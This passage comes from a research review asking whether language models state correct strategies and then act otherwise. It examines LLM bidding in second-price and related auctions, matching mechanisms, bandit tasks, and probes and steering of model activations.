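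| Gemma 3 27B | $0.28 | $5.50 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | $0.28 | $3.00 | 97–98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.82 | $2.30 | 97–98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.40 | $1.50 | 97–98% |

For all four models, most of the error was already in the plan. GPT-4o's bids were about $3 from value on average but only $0.28 from the planned amount, so nearly all of its error came from the plan, as did nearly all of Gemma's. The plan accounted for less of the error in Gemini and Claude, whose gaps between plan and bid were about a quarter and a third of their total errors, respectively. But even Claude's planned bids must have been about $1.50 from value on average, assuming that plans without a dollar amount were no better or worse than the rest.

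A few plans probably account for most of the gap between planned and actual bids. By the same rough calculation, correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 correspond to gaps with a standard deviation of about $2 to $3.60, yet the average gap is well under a dollar. This can happen if most bids equal the planned amount and a few are far from it. Some of those few may be mistakes by the program that extracted the amounts, since a plan can mention the bidder's value and a guess about rivals as well as the intended bid.

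The bids would be expected to match the plans, because the model writes an amount in the plan and can easily copy it a few words later. Zhu and colleagues asked for a plan in every auction, so there is no way to tell whether writing one changed the bids. Shah and colleagues collected plans in the same way, but use them "only as a diagnostic" and base no claims on them.

The amount the model wrote down was usually wrong, so it seldom worked out the right bid, wrote it down and then submitted a different one. The match between its plans and its bids rules out this common picture of the knowing-doing gap.

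### What the plans recommend

The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. GPT-4o's bid of $33.90 on a value of $34, described earlier, came from such a plan. This was the main approach in 63% of Gemini's second-price plans, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's, but only 2% of Gemma's.

Worry about overpaying also led to bids below value. With a value of $44, Gemini planned to bid $43.90 to avoid a loss, although bidding $44 carries no such risk under the second-price rule. This type of plan was the most common for Gemma, at 38%, and the second most common for GPT-4o, at 28%. The judge rarely accepted this label, so these two percentages are less reliable than the general finding that the plans favored bidding below value.

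Some plans began with a guess about the rivals' bids. GPT-4o, with a value of $33, predicted that the others would bid around $25 to $30 and planned to bid $31. A bid based on this guess could not do better than the truthful bid of $33, but the guess gave the model a reason to bid less.

Raising the chance of winning was the main aim of 30% of Claude's plans, an unusually high share. GPT-4o occasionally had the same aim. In one case, it had a value of $14 and bid $14.50 to make winning more likely, but the extra 50 cents could only add wins that lost money.

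The largest errors came from 4,541 plans in which the program found no rule for bidding at, above or below value. In the printed example, Gemini had a value of $17, took half of it as a good starting point and bid $8.50. Bidding half of one's value is a rule based on value, but the phrase lists seem to have missed it, so this category may contain plans of several kinds.

The bids that followed these plans averaged $4.84 below value, with an average absolute deviation of $5.51. They make up about a third of all second-price bids but account for more than half of the total deviation. Gemma wrote 2,613 of the plans, described its approach as cautious or conservative in about three quarters of them, and underbid by $6.05 on average. Claude wrote 578 and overbid by only $0.27 on average. Zhu and colleagues treat Claude's plans in this category as harmless, but large overbids and underbids that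 cancel out could also produce an average so close to zero.

Each model wrote 150 plans under the plain rules. Only 19 of the 600 plans stated an intention to bid exactly the value, which is the dominant strategy, and only one referred to dominance. Claude called the auction "first-price" in 28 of its 150 plans, although the prompt said that the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Searching for set phrases can miss a correct argument in unusual words. The judge looked more broadly for any explanation of why truthful bidding is safe, and found one in only 2.7% of the four models' plans. The median plan was 68 words long, already over the limit, so a model could have left out an argument that it would have given if asked. The record shows that these models did not base their written plans on the dominant strategy, though they may have been able to state it.

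### One plan under three payment rules

If GPT-4o prefers to bid below value because of the payment rule, that preference should change when the rule does. Zhu and colleagues tested this with more than 3,500 GPT-4o plans under each of the first-, second- and third-price rules.

The correct bids are very different. With three bidders, they are two thirds of the value in the first-price auction and the full value in the second-price auction. For the third-price auction, Shah and colleagues give the equilibrium bid for N bidders with evenly spread values as (N − 1)/(N − 2) × v, or twice the value with three bidders. Bidding double sounds reckless, but it follows from how low the price is. Suppose both rivals bid twice their values, and a bidder with value v bids 2x. This bidder wins if both rivals have values below x, which has a probability proportional to x². The price is then the lower of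 the two rival bids. The lower of two values spread evenly between 0 and x averages x/3, so the price averages 2x/3. The expected profit is proportional to

x² (v − 2x/3)

which is largest when x = v, that is, when the bid is 2v.

The table compares these bids with GPT-4o's for a bidder who values the item at $34. Each GPT-4o figure is $34 multiplied by the model's average ratio of bid to value under that rule.

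| Payment rule | Equilibrium bid | GPT-4o's typical bid | Plans stating an intention to bid below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | $22.67 | $28 | 66% |
| Second-price | $34.00 | $30 | 68% |
| Third-price | $68.00 | $30 | 60% |

GPT-4o wrote much the same plan under all three rules, which was to bid below value. That is right only in the first-price auction, and even there GPT-4o bid too high. Its bids were slightly lower under the first-price rule than under the other two, so the rule may have had a small effect, but far less than it should have.

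In smaller tests, two of the other models gave similar results. Between 75% and 87% of Gemini's plans proposed bidding below value whatever the rule, and between 71% and 88% of Gemma's expressed worry about overpaying. Claude's plans varied more with the rule, and in the right direction. Of its plans, 56% proposed bidding below value under the first-price rule and 37% under the second-price rule.

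This suggests that GPT-4o applied a general habit for auctions regardless of the payment rule, rather than analyzing the second-price auction correctly and then failing to act on that analysis. Zhu and colleagues observed only the text and the bids, so they can't say where such a habit comes from.

### How well the reasoning predicts the error

The amount stated in a plan closely predicts the bid, but the reasoning around it is a weak predictor of how far the bid will be from the bidder's value. Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression to this absolute deviation, |b − v|, for all 14,073 second-price bids. The model and prompt family alone explained 17.6% of the variation, and adding all 18 features of the plan raised this to 25.1%.

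The gain is probably small for two reasons. First, the features record what kind of plan a model wrote but not the amount in it, so a plan to bid ten cents below value and a plan to bid ten dollars below can have identical features. Second, the models differed in which plans they wrote most often, so knowing the model already provides some of the information in the features.

Some features of the plans were associated with smaller bidding errors. With the model and prompt family held constant, bids were about $0.77 closer to value when the plan stated the payment rule correctly. They were $1.50 to $2.20 closer when the program detected any intention that referred to value, even an intention to overbid, than when it detected none. These associations come from plans whose content was left to the models, so they don't show that making a model repeat the payment rule would improve its bid.

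In clock auctions, too, Claude played accurately whether or not its plan recognizably stated the rule, which is to stay in while the price is below value. Its exits were $0.27 from value on average when the plan stated the rule and $0.43 when it did not. Both errors are small compared with those in its sealed bids.

### Plans to bid the true value

The most literal gap between plan and bid occurs when a model writes that it will bid its value and then bids something else. The program found 950 truthful plans, in which the model said it would bid its value, among the 14,073 second-price plans. Of the bids that followed, 77.6% were within $0.50 of value. About 213 were not, which is 1.5% of all second-price plans.

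The 1.5% is small mainly because the models rarely planned to bid truthfully. When they did, more than one in five of their bids did not count as truthful. They followed their plans more often when they planned to bid below value (97.1%) or above it (87.6%), but the test for a truthful bid is stricter. With a value of $34, any bid under $34 counts as below value, while a truthful bid has to fall in a range one dollar wide.

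The 213 bids that failed the test were off by an average of between about $2.90 and $4.60. This range follows from the average distance from value across all 950 bids, which was $1.03. The lower figure assumes that every bid that passed was off by the full $0.50, and the upper figure assumes that every bid that passed was exactly right.

By the same calculation, about 217 plans to bid below value led to bids at or above it, and about 223 plans to bid above value led to bids at or below it. Adding the earlier 213 gives about 650 apparent contradictions, less than 5% of the second-price plans.

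Many of these contradictions may be labelling errors. The phrase lists can't handle negation, so a plan that mentions bidding one's true value in order to reject it could count as a truthful plan. Zhu and colleagues consider the problem harmless for the four older models because those models' plans almost never mention bidding below value in order to reject it. That doesn't address plans that reject truthful bidding, which are the ones that matter here. The problem was serious for GPT-5, a stronger model. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same lists to it, the program marked 198 plans as contradicting their bids, although all of those bids were within $0.50 of value.

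Several hundred plans must also have more than one label, because the counts for the four groups (below value, at value, above value and no rule) add up to 14,757, which is 684 more than the number of plans. Suppose a model with a value of $34 writes that it will bid close to its true value, perhaps a dollar less, and then bids $33. The program might record intentions to bid both truthfully and below value. It would then count the $33 bid as a failure to follow the truthful plan, although the model did what it had written.

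Repeated responses also make the number of separate cases uncertain. The models ran at a temperature of 0.5, which allows only moderate randomness, and roughly 40% of the second-price plans are exact duplicates, with the same model, prompt, value and bid. Removing the repeats leaves 8,839 plans and hardly changes the main results, but a group as small as 213 could contain far fewer distinct responses.

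The program may also have missed truthful plans in unfamiliar wording, including some that the model did not follow, so the true number of contradictions could be higher or lower than 213. At the median length, the 213 plans total about 14,500 words, so one person could read them all in an afternoon and count the real contradictions.

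## The same comparison in newer and stronger models

Zhu and colleagues left the strongest models out of their main experiment because a model that reasons well might not show the difficulties they wanted to study. They tested four such models separately: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models wrote 5,985 plans, 5,235 of them in sealed second-price auctions. With the ordinary description of the rules, their bids differed from the bidder's value by $0.03 on average, compared with $3.20 for the four older models. The newer models made large errors only when Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule.

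### Plans that argue for the truthful bid

Most plans from the older models were to bid below value. Plans from the newer models often included arguments for bidding exactly the value, for example that a higher bid risks winning at a price above that value. To count such arguments, Zhu and colleagues added search terms for formal reasoning, such as proofs of dominance and equilibrium formulas. In the table below, the first three columns of figures cover sealed-auction plans under all the prompts, and the last two give the average distance between bid and value under two descriptions of the payment rule.

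| Model | Formal dominance argument | Informal statement that truthful bidding is right | Reason why it is safe, according to the judge | Error, ordinary wording | Error, reworded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 27% | 54% | $0 | $0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 52% | 49% | $0 | $0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 28% | 58% | $0 | about $8.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 26% | 26% | $0.12 | $2.24 |

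No older model gave a formal argument in more than 1.2% of its plans. But formal and informal arguments are hard to tell apart. The language-model judge confirmed only about a third of the program's "formal" labels and changed many of the others to informal, so the sum of the two columns is more reliable than either one. That sum ranges from 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88% for GPT-5 mini.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their value whether or not the plan contained a formal argument, and whenever they wrote down an amount, they submitted exactly that amount. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans neither argued for truthful bidding nor said it was right. With the ordinary wording, its bids were still only 12 cents from value on average, so anyone who judged it by its plans alone would underestimate how well it bids.

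The phrase "second-highest bid" may be enough to prompt the textbook answer, so the arguments in the other models' plans don't show whether those models worked out the answer themselves.

### A reworded rule and the wrong auction

One of the prompts removed that phrase. Economists have developed "menu" descriptions to help people see why truthful reporting is safe, and Zhu and colleagues wrote one for the second-price auction. It defines the "price to win" as the highest bid by any other player. A bidder who bids more than this price wins the item and pays that price.

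The menu wording describes the same auction. If the rivals bid $20 and $30, the price to win is $30. A bidder who values the item at $34 and bids $34 wins and pays $30, which is also the second-highest bid. The menu wording should make the right bid easier to find because it presents the price as set by the rivals. The bidder wants to buy at any price below $34 and at no price above it, and a bid of $34 achieves this.

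Claude Sonnet 5 bid exactly its value under the ordinary wording but missed it by about $8.70 on average under the menu wording. Zhu and colleagues traced the errors to 145 plans, most of them written under the menu wording, in which the model derived the equilibrium formula for a first-price auction. With three bidders, that formula gives a bid of two thirds of the bidder's value.

The size of the errors fits this formula. Values in these auctions average $24.50, so bids of two thirds of value would fall short by about $8.17 on average. Bids in the 145 cases averaged $8.81 below value, which is what the formula would give if the values drawn happened to average a little over $26. The average error across all auctions with the menu wording was almost the same, so Claude Sonnet 5 probably applied the formula in nearly all of them.

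Claude Sonnet 5 therefore made its mistake at the first step, when it misidentified the auction as first-price. It then derived the correct bid for a first-price auction and submitted it, so its action was consistent with its reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 5 argues for truthful bidding under one wording and bids something else under another, which someone could still call a knowing-doing gap. Quizzing the model in the ordinary wording and then running the auction in the menu wording would produce this mismatch. The model's plans explain the mismatch because they show which auction it was trying to play. A researcher with only the quiz answers and the bids could not distinguish this model from one that recognized the second-price auction and shaded its bid anyway.

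The result counts against the idea that Claude Sonnet 5 works out the truthful bid from the rules each time, since a bidder who did so would not need the words "second-highest". But the ordinary description also explains how a winner's earnings are calculated, and the menu version does not. Testing a third description that kept the calculation and dropped the phrase would show which of the two matters.

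Formal reasoning in a plan therefore doesn't guarantee a good bid. The 43% in the table may also include plans with formal arguments for the wrong auction, because the search picks up equilibrium formulas as well as dominance proofs. If it includes all 145 wrong-auction plans, only about 34% of Claude Sonnet 5's plans contain a formal argument that fits the auction.

The menu wording had no effect on GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, and neither model ever derived another auction's equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only nine plans, too few to explain most of its errors across all the prompts. The older models already underbid without the menu wording, and they bid about as badly with it.

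Claude Sonnet 5 was also sensitive to wording in the clock auction. With the standard text, it dropped out an average of $0.49 from its value, or about one price step. With a text written for auctions in which bidders' values tend to rise and fall together, the average was $2.12. Zhu and colleagues have run tests in which the prompt contains a false explanation of why a bid is safe, but they have not yet released the results. Those tests could show whether the stronger models check such a claim against the rules or follow it without checking.

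### Two Llama models and a parsing bug

If all three bidders in a second-price auction bid two thirds of their values, the one with the highest value still wins, and pays a third less than if everyone had bid truthfully. Checking who wins or how much the bidders earn would therefore not reveal their mistake.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report an auction test that produced sound outcomes with untruthful bids. They were developing software that checks the messages AI agents exchange when they negotiate, and one test was a sealed-bid, second-price auction for a single item. In their printed example, the three bidders value the item at 40, 65 and 90. They ran 30 trials with each of two Llama models from Meta and checked whether the winning bid equalled the winner's value.

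| Model | Truthful winning bids | Range of winning bids | Item went to the bidder with the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | always 90 | 30 of 30 |

An exact match is a strict test, but Llama 3.1 8B's errors were larger than rounding. Its bids had a standard deviation of 5.43, and they averaged only 0.93 below value because overbids and underbids cancelled out. If the rivals bid 40 and 65, none of these errors cost anything, since every bid between 75 and 100 wins at a price of 65. Albayaydh and Zhao rightly point out that checking outcomes alone would not have revealed the difference between the models.

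Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that whether strategy-proofness "worked" depended on the model, but the auction was strategy-proof for both models, which differed in whether they played the dominant strategy. The evidence for that difference is also weaker than 30 trials would normally provide. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, so the trials seem to repeat one case instead of covering many values. Neither model is new. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Llama 4 Scout came out in 2025. Albayaydh and Zhao did not save the auction transcripts, so nobody can compare what the models wrote with what they bid.

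In Albayaydh and Zhao's first results, Llama 4 Scout appeared to bid untruthfully in some trials. This was due to a bug in the program that read the bids, which took the first number in each response instead of the last. When the model numbered the steps of its reasoning, the program could mistake a step number for the bid. After Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, every winning bid was truthful. The bug affected only responses with reasoning before the bid, so a model that reasoned and bid correctly could appear to have ignored its own reasoning.

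Zhu and colleagues had similar measurement problems with their stronger models. Besides the 198 GPT-5 plans that their phrase lists wrongly marked as contradicting truthful bids, an early version of their clock-auction analysis matched exit prices to the wrong bidders. The logs listed exits in the order bidders left, but the program read them as if they were in the order of the bidders' names. This exaggerated the stronger models' errors roughly tenfold. Such mistakes matter more as models improve, because when a model almost never errs, a few misread responses can make up most of the errors a study reports.

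### Truthful rankings in matching markets

Matching procedures allow a different kind of check, because truthful ranking is the dominant strategy in only some of them. A model that ranks truthfully for that reason should be less truthful in the others. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its extended reasoning switched off. Five applicants competed for five places, and each could see everyone's preferences and priorities. The prompts explained the steps of the procedure without naming it or mentioning dominant strategies. A ranking counted as truthful only if the whole list was in the true order.

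| Procedure | How it assigns places | Is truthful ranking dominant for applicants? | Truthful lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants go in random order, and each gets the highest place on their list that is still free | Yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Places hold applicants provisionally until nobody is rejected | Yes | 95% |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants point to their favourite places, places point to their highest-priority applicants, and everyone in a closed loop gets the place they point to; the rest repeat the process | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
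| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Deferred acceptance, rerun after removing applications that blocked others without helping the applicant | No | 87% |
| Boston mechanism | Like deferred acceptance, but every acceptance is final at once | No | Far lower |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance are averages over two sets of preferences from an earlier experiment with people, and the models received much the same instructions as those people. About 55% of the people ranked truthfully under deferred acceptance and about 70% under the efficiency-adjusted version. The models were truthful more often than people under both. Unlike people, they were truthful more often under deferred acceptance, where ranking truthfully is the dominant strategy, than under the efficiency-adjusted version.

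Top trading cycles is an exception to this pattern. Truthful ranking is the dominant strategy under it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally less truthful there than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where truthful ranking is not dominant. GPT-5.2 mostly showed the opposite difference. The difficulty of the rules may explain more than their incentives do. Both models were almost perfectly truthful under random serial dictatorship, which can be described in one sentence, and less truthful when they had to follow chains of applicants and places. Hoshino and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not tell whether the models misunderstood the rules or strategized too elaborately.

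The setting described in the prompt also affected how often GPT-5.2 ranked truthfully. Under three of the procedures, it did so less often for a job market than for admission to high schools or nursery schools. Two of the three were deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, in which truthful ranking is dominant regardless of the setting.

Low truthfulness is reasonable under the Boston mechanism. An applicant who uses their first choice on a place they can't get may find their second choice already full, so ranking a safer place first can help. Models that misreported under this mechanism often got places they preferred to those they would have got if everyone had been truthful. Misreporting often left models worse off under the efficiency-adjusted procedure.

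The deferred acceptance prompt that Hoshino and colleagues print includes the extra steps of the efficiency-adjusted version, under which truthful ranking is not dominant. The paper probably misprints the prompt the models received. If the models had read the same text in both conditions, they should have been about equally truthful in both, but their truthfulness differed in almost every comparison.

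Hoshino and colleagues remark that the models' written reasoning sometimes named a procedure or mentioned dominant strategies without prompting, but they did not count these cases or compare them with the submitted lists. Their results therefore can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash ever wrote that truthful ranking was dominant under top trading cycles and then misreported its preferences.

### Which models show a gap

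None of these studies shows a newer model stating that truthful play is dominant in the game it is playing and then doing something else. There is good evidence against such a gap for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini in the sealed second-price auction, where they always bid correctly and usually gave correct arguments. Claude Sonnet 5's large errors came from misreading the auction. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's plan contained a formal argument, its bids differed from its value by $0.20 on average. That is a total of about $38 over about 190 plans, and the nine plans that described the wrong auction could account for all of it.

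Researchers have found departures from the dominant strategy in Llama 3.1 8B and in both models in the matching study, but have not compared those departures with the models' explanations.

The most likely real cases of a correct argument followed by a wrong bid come from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. About 40 of its plans received the "formal argument" label, and the bids in that group were $3.68 from value on average. Only one of its plans derived the equilibrium of a different auction. Some of the others may just repeat words from prompts with instructions to look for dominated bids, so someone would have to read them to find out whether they are real cases.

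A limited search found no auction or matching test of models newer than those described here, so it is unknown whether the strongest models of late 2026 state the dominant strategy but fail to act on it. Two studies from the second half of 2026 report agents that fail to turn sound principles or available information into good moves, but *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) covers board games and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* covers grid worlds.

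## Evidence from other decision tasks and from models' internal activations

In the auctions, most of the error was already in the written plan. In some other decision tasks, a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. Researchers have also searched for the relevant information in models' activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Few of these tasks have a dominant strategy, so they are more useful for studying what might cause a gap between plan and action than for estimating the size of that gap in auctions.

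### Scoring the right button and pressing another

Schmied and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a bandit problem, in which the model chooses among several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an average that the model isn't told. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, and it has to divide them between the button that has given the best rewards so far and buttons it has rarely or never pressed.

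One standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. It gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times this button was pressed. The square root is an uncertainty bonus that is smaller for buttons with more presses. Suppose that after ten presses, red has averaged a reward of 0.60 over six presses and blue has averaged 0.50 over four. Red scores 0.60 + 0.88 = 1.48 and blue scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the rule picks blue despite its lower average. A green button with no presses would have an infinite score, so the rule would pick it first.

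Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write down the rule, calculate the scores and press a button accordingly. It played 64 games, for a total of 3,200 presses. To measure "knowing", they recalculated the scores and checked whether the model had given the highest score to the right button, even if its arithmetic was rough. To measure "doing", they called a press optimal if the button had the highest score of all, greedy if it had the highest score only among buttons the model had already tried, and "other" if neither.

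The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations (89% according to the appendix), but after a correct calculation it usually pressed the greedy button instead. The greedy share is 64% in the paper's introduction and 58% in the results section, with 21% optimal. The 58% may be a share of all presses, in which case greedy presses would make up about two thirds of those that followed a correct calculation.

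Under these definitions, a greedy press is possible only while some button is still untried, because once the model has tried them all, the best tried button is the best button. The finding is therefore only about failures to try something new. A model that never tries the last button can also make the same mistake 40 times in one game, so the 3,200 presses contain far fewer independent cases.

In the printed example, Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later, but then it wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. The press matched Gemma's written conclusion, much as bids matched plans in the auctions. The mistake was in the conclusion, which contradicted the scores Gemma had just written.

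UCB is also not a dominant strategy. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the two larger Gemma models did better choosing in their own way than UCB did, because UCB spends its first 20 presses trying each button once. A model that pressed greedily in the knowing-doing test was not following instructions, but greedy presses were not always a bad way to earn rewards.

### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote its reasoning, pressed a button and received a reward, and the training raised the probability of reasoning and presses that earned more. After 30,000 updates, both models came closer to the reward from always pressing the best button.

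In games with ten buttons, the 2B model tried only about 40% of them before training. Training raised this by about 12 percentage points, and an extra reward for pressing an untried button raised it further, to about 70%. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, training improved the 2B model's average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing almost every game to drawing on average.

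Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they did not measure this directly. They tested the 27B model for the gap before any training and do not report repeating the test on a trained model. A trained model might earn more because it calculates better, follows its calculations more often, or has learned to try new buttons.

Using a program to make the models press every button once at the start was simpler than training and had a larger effect. With this change, Gemma 2 27B almost matched UCB, which suggests that the model could choose well among buttons it had tried and that its main weakness was exploration.

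*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the bandit result to explain why small models that search scientific papers for answers often get stuck in loops. A model may correctly state that the answer is probably in another section and then repeat the search that just failed. Wang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write a short plan, called a draft, before using their search tools. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the draft and for the rest of the response.

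They measured efficiency with a score that combines accuracy with the number of turns the model took:

score = accuracy × √(1 − turns used / turns allowed)

Under this formula, a model that uses half its turns keeps about 71% of its accuracy. Across two benchmarks, the training improved the score by 5.5% on average for the smaller model and 3.2% for the larger one. Accuracy rose by only 0.5% and 1.7%, respectively, compared with a standard reinforcement learning method.

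The training therefore mostly reduced the number of turns. Neither reward measures whether the model followed its draft. The draft's reward depends on whether the final answer was correct and on the probability the model assigned to the draft's wording. A model could earn both rewards with a vague draft and a good search, so the improvement is weak evidence that the models became better at following their plans.

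### Reading beliefs from activations

A model's written reasoning may leave out information that the model has. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a repeated game with two actions per player, a variant of poker, and a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word.

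In the repeated game, the opponent chose between its two actions with fixed probabilities that the model could only infer from past rounds. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the activations at the last word of the prompt, just before the model chose. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts the opponent's probabilities from weighted sums of the activations:

prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Sobotka and colleagues knew the true probabilities, so they could train the probe on some games and test it on others. For comparison, they asked the models directly to estimate the opponent's probabilities.

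The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five tasks. The exception was guessing the secret word, where Sobotka and colleagues had to use a cruder method. They call the probe's prediction an "internal belief", but they mean only that the model's activations contain the information in a simple form, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

A probe can also do some of the inference itself. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the payoffs and past moves in the prompt instead of the model's activations. This predictor did no better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium, so the model must have done some of that inference. It predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, which is unsurprising because counting the opponent's past moves gives a good estimate.

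Sobotka and colleagues next calculated the best response to each decoded belief. In about 95% of games, that response would have earned more than the model's own play. This percentage can exaggerate the problem because it compares a single action with the probabilities the model gave to both actions. Even if a model gave the better action a probability of 99%, always playing that action would count as a gain.

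The average payoffs are better evidence. Llama's average payoff was only 34.4% of the way from what random choices would earn to the best possible. The conclusion also held when Sobotka and colleagues used each model's most probable action instead of its probabilities. However, the models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning, so this tested their immediate choices.

GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026, did much better. It would have raised its payoff by best responding to its stated beliefs in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

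### Matrix games with a dominant action

In Sobotka and colleagues' example game, the model earns 4.2 or 4.4 points from action A, depending on the opponent's move, and 9.6 or 7.9 from action B. B is strictly dominant because it earns more in both cases, so the model doesn't need any belief about the opponent to choose it.

Sobotka and colleagues drew every payoff at random from the same range, so B had an even chance of a higher payoff than A against each of the opponent's two moves. The two comparisons are independent, so in about half of the games both favored the same action, which was then dominant for the model.

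When a game has a dominant action, the best response to any belief, even a badly wrong one, is to choose it. Comparing the payoffs alone could therefore have earned the models part of the payoff that Sobotka and colleagues attribute to using the decoded beliefs. At most about 5% of games showed no gain, so the models must have given the dominated action some probability in roughly nine out of ten games with a dominant one. Sobotka and colleagues do not report these games separately, so it is unclear how much probability the models gave it.

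Dominance may also help explain why GPT-5.4 mini did worse with three actions. If both players have three actions and the payoffs are random, only one game in nine has a dominant action, so the model has to rely on its beliefs more often.

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, September 2026) separates games by their structure. It covers all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. In 36 of these games, both players have a dominant action. The four models were Llama 3.1, gpt-oss, and Qwen2.5 before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The models played each game once, with no earlier rounds to learn from.

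All four models came closest to equilibrium play in games where both players had a dominant action. They did worse the more steps of reasoning it took to find the equilibrium, and so did people in the same games. Gpt-oss, which reasons before it answers, was close to perfect in all the games that can be solved by dominance.

However, a model can choose a dominant action without recognizing that it is dominant. The Llama and Qwen models tended to pick the action with the higher average payoff, as if the opponent were equally likely to choose either action. Suppose the top row pays 4 or 2 and the bottom row pays 3 or 1. The top row is dominant, and it also has the higher average, 3 against 2. A dominant action always has the higher average, so a model that compares averages will choose the dominant action whenever there is one.

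Choosing the row with the higher average payoff can fail when only the opponent has a dominant action. Suppose the top row gives 4 in the first column and 2 in the second, the bottom row gives 1 and 3, and the opponent's dominant action is the second column. The bottom row is better because it gives 3 rather than 2, but the top row has the higher average. The three models tended to choose the wrong action in games like this one.

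Ferraz and colleagues could decode from the activations of all four models which action had the higher average payoff for the model, but they could not decode the same fact about the opponent better than chance. After accounting for the actual payoffs, the strength of the decoded signal reliably predicted the choice only in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, where a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with an increase of about five percentage points in the expected choice. The untuned version made almost the same choices but showed no such link. The same behaviour can therefore accompany different internal processing, and finding a signal in the activations is not enough to show that it guides the choice.

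### Editing activations and editing text

Researchers can test whether a decoded belief affects a model's actions by changing the belief, which is called steering, and seeing what the model does. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the model's activations in the direction that their probe associated with a particular belief about the opponent while the model was choosing. They checked whether its choices moved towards those it made when that belief was true.

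In the matrix games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the rate for gpt-oss was close to chance. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the beliefs influence actions only weakly. But the matrix game result is hard to interpret, because a player with a dominant action should not change its action when its beliefs change. If steering worked at the chance rate of 50% in half the games and 90% of the time in the others, the overall rate would also be 70%.

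A weak effect can have other causes too. The probe may have found only part of the model's representation of the opponent, or the change to the activations may have been at the wrong layer or of the wrong size. When Sobotka and colleagues instead wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed much more, but their payoffs did not consistently rise.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the October 2026 study of grid worlds, compared edits to text and to activations more directly. Gpt-oss 20B had to cross a small maze, collecting a key and opening a door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning and inserted a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. Separately, they edited the activations for up to 12 words or word pieces at the end of the reasoning so far. The table shows how often each change produced the intended move.

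| Change | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Inserted sentence, when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70% | 100% |
| Inserted sentence, when that probability was at least 95% | 62.5% |
| Push along a direction linked to the intended move | 3.6% |
| Random push of the same size | 3.6% |
| All activations in the window replaced with those from another decision | 20.8% |

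A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered. The activation edits failed to change the move, even though the same activations clearly indicated how close the model was to a decision. But how close a model is to deciding doesn't indicate which move it favors, so these activations may have been a poor place to try to change the move.

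The study also measured how well the moves fitted what the model appeared to believe and want. The researchers used a probe to decode the model's beliefs about the maze and inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best one. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning did not make the decoded beliefs more accurate. The probe found the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

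However, the loss depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29% before. When a move appears to go against the model's preferences, the researchers may have inferred those preferences wrongly.

Three cases don't depend on such estimates. In each, gpt-oss moved into a wall, although it correctly said in a separate query that the wall was there. This is close to a correct quiz answer followed by a wrong bid. But the researchers selected the three cases as examples of failure, so we can't infer from them how common such mistakes are.

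### Which causes have experimental support

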